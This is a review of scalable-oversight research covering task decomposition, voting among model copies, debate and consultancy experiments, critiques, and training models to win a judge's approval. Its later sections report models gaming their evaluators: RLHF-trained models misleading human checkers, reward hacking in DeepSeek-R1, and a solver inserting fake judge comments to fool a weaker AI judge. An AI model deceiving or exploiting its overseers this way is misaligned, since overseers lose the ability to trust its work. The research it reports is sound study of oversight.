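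The team tested the method on 40 popular books from 2020 that the model had not seen. Two people read each book and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, matching some human summaries, but on average the model's were much worse. Its final summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single level, because mistakes from the lower levels carried into them.

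Some errors came from missing context rather than poor summarising. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants to dance, but the model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues had tried to prevent such errors by including summaries of earlier passages. They thought that letting the model choose where to divide the text might help further, but perhaps not when a theme, such as growing resentment, is built from details too minor for any chapter summary to mention.

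Models can now read a whole novel at once, so this task no longer requires splitting. For longer texts, *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a method in which the model itself decides how to divide the text, looks at the results and can try again.

### Answering sub-questions separately

An early test with GPT-3 suggests that splitting helps most when the procedure is obvious. The research group EleutherAI gave the model arithmetic problems with nested brackets, such as (9 × 2 + 7) × 1 − 1. It solved 66% of the simplest problems when it worked outwards from the innermost bracket, and 15% when it answered directly. On the most deeply nested problems, those rates fell to 17% and 2%. But on multiple-choice word problems, where it first had to work out which calculation to do, it scored close to the 20% expected from guessing even when it wrote out steps.

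Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, came closer to measuring what separation costs. They gave an Anthropic model 1,200 questions on general knowledge, elementary science and common misconceptions, and had it answer in different ways:

| How the model answered | Correct, % |
|---|---|
| Directly, after seeing example questions | 79.7 |
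| With an ordinary chain of thought | 86.0 |
| With sub-questions, all in one text | 85.6 |
| With sub-questions, each answered in a separate conversation | 81.8 |

Breaking the question into parts lowered accuracy almost not at all as long as the model could still see the whole question. Hiding the rest of the question while the model answered each part lowered accuracy by nearly four percentage points, though it was still higher than when the model answered directly.

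Splitting a problem removes misleading context as well as useful context, so it can also help. When the researchers added misleading cues, such as a user's suggested answer, accuracy fell by 11.3 points with an ordinary chain of thought but by only 3.6 points when the model answered sub-questions in separate conversations, where it usually couldn't see the cue.

A bad split can make a question impossible to answer. *AgentWeave* (2026), which describes a system for running AI agents, gives the example of a question about *We're No Angels*, a film about three escaped convicts. The question names the actors who played two of them and asks who played the third. Splitting it between sentences leaves one part that contains no question and another that doesn't identify the film. The system leaves such questions whole.

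### Rewarding steps without separating them

Developers can avoid much of this loss by letting a model see the whole problem and splitting only the grading of its solution into steps. A grader who reads a solution line by line can still see the question and all the earlier lines.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared this kind of marking with checking only the final answer. Their model solved school arithmetic problems, and people looked for the first serious mistake in its solutions. The two kinds of training led to similar numbers of wrong answers. For example, 16.6% of answers were wrong after training on final answers and 14.8% after training on solutions written by people, when a second model chose among the solutions in both cases. The reasoning differed more. Among solutions with the right final answer,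 at least 12.4% contained a mistake when training rewarded only final answers, compared with 3.8% for the best method that judged steps. (The people marking them often disagreed, so these figures are rough.)

On harder problems, marking steps also improved the answers. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human judgements of single steps in solutions to competition mathematics problems. They trained one grader on these judgements and another on whether final answers were right. Each grader then picked the solution it rated highest from many that a model had written. The step grader rated a solution by multiplying its estimates of the probability that each step was correct. Its choices were right on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, its choices were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the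 other grader's choices and 61.3% for the model's most common answer.

Lightman and colleagues used the grader only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Such training proved difficult for DeepSeek, which tried step graders early in its work on R1 and gave them up. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the developers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was right, and they expected the model to learn to fool the grader. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports this kind of reward hacking with a different learned grader, which scored helpfulness.

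Researchers have since looked for ways to judge steps without a large collection of human marks. In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a program checks the steps, which removes the need for a learned grader but works only for steps that a program can check. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to predict whether a solution will turn out right, and finds that the model also gets better at judging the steps. Uesato and colleagues had similarly found in 2022 that graders trained only on final answers agreed more closely with people's marks for the steps than with the final-answer labels.

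### How errors add up

Rare mistakes add up over many steps, as they did in the iron tree. If each step is right with probability p, errors are independent and every step matters, all s steps are right with probability pˢ. With p = 0.99, the chance of getting 100 steps right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps, it is about one in 23,000.

A small improvement in accuracy at each step may therefore let a model complete much longer tasks, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. If errors are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of getting through 69 steps, and a model with 99.9% accuracy has the same chance of getting through 693. They also found that errors aren't independent when one model does the whole task. A model was more likely to make new mistakes when its context contained its earlier ones, although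 letting it reason before each answer reduced this effect.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, dealt with both problems by giving every step to a fresh copy of the model and taking votes. Copies keep answering until one answer is k votes ahead of any other. If there is only one plausible wrong answer, the chance that the right one wins is

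1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Raising this to the power s gives the chance of getting every step right. For p = 0.99, the results are:

| Votes an answer must lead by | All of 100 steps right | All of a million steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 37% | practically 0 |
| 2 | 99% | practically 0 |
| 3 | 99.99% | 36% |
| 4 | over 99.99% | 99% |

The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a few more votes per step.

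Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. They used 20 discs, which take 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Leading reasoning models working alone had failed beyond five or six discs, which take 31 or 63 moves. The team used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that made roughly one error in a thousand moves. They accepted a move only when it led by three votes, and the system completed every move correctly.

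A short computer program can also solve the puzzle, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They wanted to know whether a language model could follow instructions for a million steps without a mistake, so they told every copy of the model the rule for choosing the next move. Each copy needed only that rule, the positions of the discs and the previous move. The puzzle can therefore be split into single moves without losing anything needed to solve it, unlike a film review or a novel.

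### When voting can't help

As with juries, voting can't correct a mistake that most of the voters share. Suppose that 60% of copies give the same wrong answer on one step, and the rest get it right. Requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of getting that step right from 40% to about 23%. The chance of getting the whole task right can't be higher than that, however reliable the other steps are. Or suppose that each step has a 1% chance of being one that every copy gets wrong. Then the chance of getting through 100 steps without an error is at most 37%, however many copies vote.

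Shared errors appeared even in the Hanoi experiment. The first two votes were both wrong more often than would happen by chance, and one step took 18 rounds of voting. The team reduced these errors by discarding answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because they often came from copies whose reasoning had gone wrong.

Using different models doesn't reliably make errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

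A majority vote can be less accurate than its best voter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, but the best model alone scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but counting votes couldn't show which one was right. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that if voters' errors have a correlation of 0.1, the vote share of a thousand voters varies as much as that of about ten independent voters.

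Voting on the steps also can't correct a bad plan. The rule that Meyerson and colleagues gave their model works only for an even number of discs. With 21 discs, the tower would end up on the wrong peg even if every copy followed the rule perfectly. Similarly, a thousand copies shown only the passage from *Pride and Prejudice* might all vote for marriage.

Meyerson and colleagues call carrying out a plan *execution* and coming up with one *insight*. They tested only execution, apart from early experiments in which models proposed ways to split up the multiplication of large numbers and voted on them. The results were promising, but multiplication has well-known methods, so they don't show whether models can split a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

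A theoretical result suggests that good splits often exist. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that any problem a computer can solve has a recursive split, and that splitting can exponentially reduce the amount of text a model needs in view at once. But the proof concerns problems that some program could already solve given enough time, and nobody has such a program for judging whether a novel is good.

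### What gets lost between the pieces

Even with a good plan, a team can lose information as it passes instructions down and findings back up. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (Rong He, 2026) estimates this loss for teams of AI agents doing research. When a search returned a single result, an agent's next message used it only 57% of the time. In records of other teams, about one set of instructions in 16 led to work that missed the point. Assuming the same losses at every level, a team with two levels would deliver 54% as many findings as one agent doing everything, and a team with four levels only 15%.

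These estimates probably overstate how much useful information is lost, because an agent loses nothing useful by ignoring an irrelevant search result. They also assume that agents summarise each other's reports the same way they handle search results. Adding levels also has an advantage, since the agent at the top reads less and so has fewer chances to pick up an error that stays with it to the end.

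How much information is lost depends heavily on the model. *Governance at the Boundary* (2026) divided identity and money-laundering checks at a bank among several agents. With a model of 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network), 56–85% of the relevant facts faded or disappeared as they passed between agents, compared with 3–6% with GPT-4.1-mini. Better models may remove most of the loss from careless handovers, but they can't restore a fact that nobody recognised as important, such as a detail early in a detective story that matters only at the end.

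### What would settle the question

Splitting has worked best on arithmetic and on puzzles with a known rule, where each piece contains everything needed to finish it. It has partly worked on factual questions and book summaries. For open-ended judgement, the main direct evidence is still Ought's test with 49 film reviews. Ought hoped to show that splitting a problem into five levels of steps works better than two, but it couldn't even detect a difference between two levels and one.

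A better test would use questions that call for judgement but whose answers later became known. For example, people could predict which of several hundred published psychology findings held up when other laboratories repeated the studies. Someone who didn't know the outcomes would split each question, and judges would see one piece each. Other people would read the whole study and spend the same total time on it. The researchers would fix the rule for combining judgements in advance, which Ought did not do, and would vary how many levels of sub-questions they used.

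If accuracy kept rising with depth until it matched or passed that of the people who read everything, that would be strong evidence for Christiano's view that judgement can be divided. If it levelled off well below theirs, the questions might have been split badly. But if it still levelled off there after many skilled people and capable models had tried different ways of splitting the questions, that would be good evidence that the judgement depended on seeing the whole.

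## Do people judge more accurately after hearing a debate or a critique?

People judge more accurately after a debate when the debaters can quote a text that the judges can't read. When judges can see everything the debaters can, the gains are smaller and less certain, and some judges do worse.

Most of the experiments use multiple-choice questions, and the debaters are either people or AI systems. Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer the researchers assign. That answer is wrong half the time, and the judge doesn't know when.

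### When the judge can look at the text

Early experiments found no benefit from debate. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used stories from QuALITY, as Bowman and colleagues did. For each question, hired writers argued briefly for the correct answer and for a tempting wrong one, quoting the story in both arguments. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the story. Some also saw the quotations, and others saw both the quotations and the arguments. The quotations made judges more accurate, but judges did best when they saw them without the arguments.

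The two arguments included no rebuttals, which might have been the problem. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by many of the same researchers, added a rebuttal to each. It also used better judges and gave them up to five minutes. Judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with only the story and the quotations, 72.8% when the arguments were added, and 72.2% when the rebuttals were added too. These differences could easily be due to chance. In both experiments, though, judges could search the story for the answer themselves, so they had little need for the debate.

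### When only the debaters can read the text

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story from the judge. Nineteen people, mostly from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. The judge's score was

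log₂ p − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability on the right answer and t is the number of times the judge continued. A judge who reached 80% after continuing three times would score −0.32 − 0.15 = −0.47. Giving each answer 50% at the start would score −1.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a larger experiment on the same kind of question, with AI systems doing all the arguing. For each turn, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 arguments, and a model picked the most persuasive. The judges were 21 people and, separately, language models.

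| Experiment | Judges | Advisers | Judge alone, % correct | Consultancy, % correct | Debate, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | not tested | 74 | 84 |
| Michael and colleagues | People | GPT-4 | not tested | 80 | 78 |
| Khan and colleagues | People | GPT-4 Turbo | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | GPT-4 Turbo | 48 | 54 | 76 |

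Consultancy fails when the consultant is a good liar. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge never got the consultant to reveal the decisive evidence, which an opponent would have quoted. Consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did, 5.8% on average compared with 3.5%, so the amount of evidence doesn't explain why judges did worse with consultants than with debaters.

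GPT-4 lied badly, which helps to explain why debate had no advantage there. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. It also kept repeating the same quotations. (The comparison between conditions isn't perfectly clean, because the team introduced consultancy several months after the debates had begun, and the mix of participants changed over that time.)

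In Khan and colleagues' experiment, debate closed about 60% of the gap in accuracy between guessing and reading the story. A language model that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time. The human judges' confidence was also a useful guide to their accuracy. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those answers were right. Letting the judge question the debaters made no difference.

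These results depend on quotations that the judge can trust. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right. The experiments are therefore better evidence about cases such as a long contract that a user has no time to read than about a mathematical argument that the user can read in full but can't follow.

### When the judge can see everything

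In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) examined that harder case with nine sets of questions, on subjects including mathematics, logic and graduate-level science. All the participants were language models. Copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B, the weakest. For three of the sets, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see.

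Debate beat consultancy on every set of questions, but its advantage over asking the judge directly was much less consistent. When the questions were about an article hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, and all of them did better still when they could read the article. On text questions with no hidden article, debate helped GPT-3.5 and made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. It reduced the accuracy of Gemma 7B and of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself.

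Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, while Gemini 1.5 Pro faced debaters no more capable than itself. If so, debate helps only when the debaters are more capable than the judge, but not by too much. They also suggest a less worrying explanation, that developers train models to answer questions but rarely to judge debates. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that when no information is hidden from the judge, debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

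### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on subjects about which many people already have opinions. People with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judged 121 claims about it, and language models judged claims about climate change. Debate improved accuracy by up to 15.2% among people with mainstream views on COVID-19, who were already more likely to be right, but by only 4.7% among sceptics.

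Carro and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern on less familiar subjects. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technical developments, such as supersonic aircraft, mirror-image molecules and pictures of black holes. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it paid for research into them and concluded they weren't viable. Someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably choose the false statement.

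The team analysed responses from 507 people and balanced the groups so that about half the people in each started with a false belief about the general subject. Each person chose a statement, read three rounds of argument written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In the table, p is the probability of a change at least this large if the method had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests. Researchers usually treat p below .05 as evidence of an effect.

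| What happened between the two choices | Number judging | Correct before, % | Correct after, % | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3 | 48.8 | 1.0 |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3 | 57.6 | .028 |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 89 people | 50.6 | 58.4 | 1.0 |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 127 people | 52.0 | 62.2 | .369 |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI systems | 105 people | 50.5 | 57.1 | 1.0 |
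| Debate, with a majority vote of three | 72 groups | 43.1 | 62.5 | .028 |
| Debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 72 groups | 45.8 | 65.3 | .028 |

After debate, 19 people switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and 4 switched from right to wrong. After consultancy, 16 switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one. Yet consultancy raised confidence more, from 57 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 58 to 68 for debate. People evidently found a single adviser convincing whether or not the adviser was right.

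The debate group's initial score was also unusually low, so part of its improvement might have come from luckier guesses the second time. Its final score of 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than chance, since 92 people tossing coins would get at least that many right about 9% of the time. But luck alone wouldn't explain why about 35% of those who started wrong switched, compared with 11% of those who started right. After consultancy, those figures were 41% and 44%. So the debates do seem to have moved people towards the truth, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

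People who began with a false general belief gained most from the debate. Their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, though they were still wrong more often than right. Accuracy among those who began with a true belief rose from 61.7% to 70.2%, but they had less room to improve. The sceptics in Rahman and colleagues' study may have gained less because people hold firmer views about COVID-19 than about mirror-image molecules.

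Carro and colleagues' results don't establish their suggestion that the benefit carries over to related questions. They base it on a group that answered a related question and ended up about as accurate as the main debate group. The related-question group's accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, and the two scores come from different questions, so the second set may have been easier. The difference between the two groups' final scores is also very uncertain, since the data are compatible with either group being 13 points or more ahead.

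The voting results look stronger, but the researchers formed the voting groups afterwards from people who had seen the same debate on their own or before a discussion. Weighting votes by confidence gave the right answer in 47 of the 72 groups, compared with 45 for a simple majority. Actual discussion barely changed accuracy, which was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after people talked to each other, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

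Language models did less well as judges. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% after debate and from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancy. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but the small model Gemma 3 4B dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, so a debate could more easily mislead them than inform them.

The team also instructed models to hold a false belief. Debate then reduced Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. These figures are weak evidence about how a model would respond to a debate that contradicted something it had learned in training, because a model that sticks to an instructed belief may just be following its instructions. Rahman and colleagues also gave their AI judges human-like personas. Those judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people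 and 69.8% for models without personas.

### What each comparison can show

Consultancy is an easy method to beat because researchers make the AI system argue for the wrong answer half the time. Suppose the system is right 90% of the time and the judge believes everything it says. The judge will be right 50% of the time in consultancy, but 90% of the time if the system can argue for the answer it thinks is right. If the judge were right 80% of the time after a debate, debate would beat consultancy by 30 percentage points but do worse than believing the system's own answer.

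| Debate does better than | What this shows |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | The arguments or the evidence in them helped |
| The judge with the same quotations | The arguments helped beyond the evidence |
| One consultant with an assigned answer | An opposing adviser protects the judge from a liar |
| Two consultants who don't reply to each other | The replies helped |
| The AI system's own answer | The judge caught mistakes that the system would have made |

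Most published gains in accuracy are measured against judges who work alone or hear from only one consultant. Parrish and colleagues, unusually, also gave other judges the same quotations without the arguments, and they found no gain from adding the arguments.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) compared a debate with hearing one consultant, or two who argued for opposite answers without replying to each other. On easier questions, the judge was right 73.5% of the time with one consultant, 82.2% with two and 82.5% with a debate, so nearly all of the gain came from hearing both sides. On harder questions, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%, so the replies may have mattered more there. Kenton and colleagues found that cutting debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect. The theoretical case for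 debate relies on each side tracing the other's argument to its weakest point, which short exchanges like these barely test.

Kenton and colleagues also tested letting the AI system choose its own side. Judges who heard a single consultant tended to accept its answer whether it was right or wrong. When the AI system faced an opponent, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers but also some of the right ones. Overall accuracy was higher with the single consultant on questions with a hidden article, and about the same in both setups on questions without one.

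A single accuracy figure can therefore hide whether the judge notices when the system is wrong, which matters most for supervision. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues found a similar trade-off with human judges in *Confirmation Bias* (AAAI 2026). They told people that a model was usually but not always right. Showing arguments for both answers didn't improve accuracy overall, though it helped when the model was wrong. In their second study, people did their own research online and became more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones.

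### Critiques

A critique is simpler than a debate because an AI system points out faults in an answer and nobody has to defend it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested critiques of summaries of short texts in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). People who saw a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. The critiques also helped people find flaws in summaries that others had written to mislead.

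A critic that finds more flaws doesn't necessarily help people judge more accurately, because some of those flaws may be trivial or imaginary. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to criticise computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did on the same code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. People working with the model caught about as many real bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

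So the person did help, mainly by rejecting bad criticisms. This is easier with code than with most arguments, since a reviewer can often run the program to see whether a bug is real. Without such a test, the judge might need someone to answer the critic, which would turn the critique into a debate.

### Resolving a disagreement together

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, have AI systems try to agree instead of trying to win. Their method, which they presented in July 2026, works like this:

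1. Two AI systems answer a question separately. If they disagree, each explains its answer.
2. Each reads the other's explanation and identifies the *crux*, the particular premise or step that they disagree about.
3. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and explains why.
4. They repeat this until they agree or have had five turns.
5. A weaker judge reads the exchange and gives a final answer.

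In the iron trial, for instance, the crux might be whether the analysis counted the women who dropped out.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 620 difficult exam questions that one system in a pair had answered correctly and the other hadn't. The judges, two small language models, were right 19.6% of the time on their own, 49.2% after a debate, and 57.0% after reading separate arguments from the two systems. After the systems tried to resolve their disagreement, the judges were right 62.1% of the time. The advantage over debate was largest for the weakest judges. In another test with stronger judges, debate did about three points better.

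The judges did very little checking, however. The two systems nearly always came to agree, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Always using the answer from the more accurate system in each pair would have given 64.6% accuracy, slightly more than the method achieved. The method also relies on both systems being honest. If they shared a mistake or wanted to mislead the judge, they could agree on a wrong answer, and this judge would almost certainly accept it.

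Identifying the crux could still help a person, who might check it more carefully than GPT-4o-mini did. Researchers could test this by stopping the exchange once the systems have found the crux and asking people to settle it before they learn whether the systems agreed.

### What a decisive study would need

The best test would use people as judges and questions that they can read in full but can't answer. Graduate-level science questions would work if the judges have never studied the subject, since experts can establish the correct answers. The AI system should choose its own answer, and the questions should include many that it gets wrong. A system may argue more convincingly for a wrong answer it chose itself than for one that researchers told it to defend.

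The researchers would randomly assign judges to four groups and give every judge the same amount of time. One group would work alone, another would see only the system's answer, and a third would read an argument for each side without replies. The fourth would read a full debate that used the same evidence. The researchers would report accuracy separately for questions the system got right and questions it got wrong.

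The study would also have to be much larger than most studies so far. Suppose judges are right 70% of the time after reading separate arguments and 75% after a debate. Researchers would need about 1,250 independent judgements in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. They would need about 290 in each group to detect a ten-point difference. Carro and colleagues had 92 people in their main debate group.

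Even a large study could miss a serious weakness in debate if the debaters weren't good enough at deceiving. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that there might be a dishonest strategy their student debaters never found. To look for one, researchers would have to give debaters many attempts against the same kind of judge and reward whichever strategies succeed.

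## What happens when models are trained to convince the judge?

A model trained to win a judge's approval often learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. Adding a critic makes this less likely, but the critic can learn to exploit them too.

In a one-off debate, the judge hears whatever arguments the debaters think of. Training repeats the debate for thousands of rounds with the same judge, and arguments that win become more common in later rounds. Even a judge that is rarely wrong may therefore end up hearing mostly the arguments that fool it.

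### Training on human approval

Companies train most chatbots partly by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training makes the chatbot more likely to write answers the reward model scores highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes wrong answers harder for people to spot.

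The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about QuALITY stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and one based on what chatbot users generally prefer. They rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests, because the evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. Afterwards, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators didn't know whether an answer or program came from before or after the training.

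| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, points | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong, before and after, % | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9, 58.5 | 41.0, 65.1 |
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8, 48.2 | 46.7, 70.2 |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3, 45.7 | 29.6, 47.9 |

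The models' own accuracy barely changed. With the first kind of reward, the evaluators did worse than chance. Evaluators who checked programs spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after the training, so lower effort doesn't explain the result. But the trained model's wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, and they were harder to read. When the team rewarded correctness instead, accuracy rose and wrong answers misled people much less often.

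In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report faults in the code that may explain part of this. The reward model never saw the stories, and the model in training saw only the first 482 tokens of stories that average about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of these openings didn't contain enough information to answer the question. So the model usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it. When they gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer model for training and let it reason before answering, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

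The critics reran only the version with general preferences, and they didn't repeat the human study. The missing text can't be the whole explanation. When they cut the text again but kept their other changes, the model's accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose, although the model learned little. The software had cut short only about 30% of the programming problems, and the critics would be somewhat surprised if that accounted for most of the effect on programs. In the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately withheld the stories from the reward model because people with limited time can't check long documents.

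The story results are weak evidence about whether a model that could give the right answer would learn to mislead people instead. A reward model that can't see the story is like a supervisor who can't check the work. But Wen and colleagues' model could usually get a higher reward only by bluffing, whereas an AI system more capable than its supervisor could often give the right answer.

### Training debaters

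*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes the first successful attempt to train language models to debate. The debaters, trained from a small Llama model, argued about stories that the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, couldn't see. Training them made the judge about four percentage points more accurate. Training a single consultant to persuade the same judge made no clear difference to its accuracy.

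After training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story. Consultants seemed to quote less, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech was repeated from their first. The debaters' new skills also worked on a different judge, GPT-4o. Across stages of training, the two judges' verdicts correlated at 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that the consultants had partly learned the quirks of the judge they trained against.

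These debaters defended answers that the researchers assigned, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate training makes a model's own answers more accurate.

### Adding a critic

Brown-Cohen and Kenton and their colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in August 2026. They expect developers to use each generation of models to judge the next, because no program can score qualities such as good writing, and people are too slow to read records that may run to millions of words. Training on an AI judge's verdicts is called *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, or RLAIF. The team added a critic to it:

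1. A model in the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as the solver, writes a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem.
2. The same model, now acting as the critic, reads the solution and replies.
3. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that stays the same throughout, reads both and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times.
4. The solver's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If the solver wins six of the eight, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.
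5. Training adjusts the model in both roles.

Developers would keep only the solver's first answer after training. The critic is there to make the reward more accurate. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems by itself. The solver started slightly below that but soon overtook the judge. The team used the true answers only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run that rewarded the solver for matching them.

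| What the solver's reward depended on | Peak accuracy on new problems, % | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's verdict, without a critic | 72.6 | Declined |
| The judge's verdict, with a critic | 74.7 | Held steady |
| The true answer | 77.3 | Levelled off |

Burns and colleagues' measure, the *performance gap recovered*, shows how much of the possible improvement the critic achieved:

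(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%.

The 45% is less precise than it looks because it is one small difference divided by another. The team did only one training run on true answers, and the margin of error for that run's peak extends down to about 75.9%. If the true peak were that low, the critic would have recovered nearly two thirds of the gap.

Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell while its reward kept rising. This matters more than the extra two points, because developers who didn't know the true answers would see only the rising reward and wouldn't know when to stop.

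To find out whether the solver was fooling the judge, the team measured how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the *Matthews correlation coefficient*:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts and FN the right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guesses scores about 0. Suppose 70 answers out of 100 are right. A judge that accepts 65 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones scores 0.63. If the solver becomes more persuasive and the judge accepts 69 right answers and 27 wrong ones, the score drops to 0.20, even though 72% of the verdicts are still correct. In the experiment, the judge's score fell steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one.

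Without a critic, the solver began using crude tricks, such as inserting fake comments from the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained these comments by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. When the team trained on a fifth of the problems, learning to please the judge carried over to new problems better than learning mathematics did, perhaps because a trick like this can work on any problem, while most mathematical skills help with only some.

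Two simpler remedies made the problem worse. When the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, the solver learned to fool it faster. When the solver had to write short numbered steps, which advocates of decomposition hope will make solutions checkable, its accuracy peaked lower and then dropped more quickly.

### Critics that mislead the judge

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs with no limit on its replies, it wrote at great length and won almost every time, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The team fixed this by limiting the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words, and all three limits worked about equally well. But 150 words may not be enough to explain a subtle mistake. Brown-Cohen and Kenton think training with debate will probably lead to such exploitation unless developers restrict the players.

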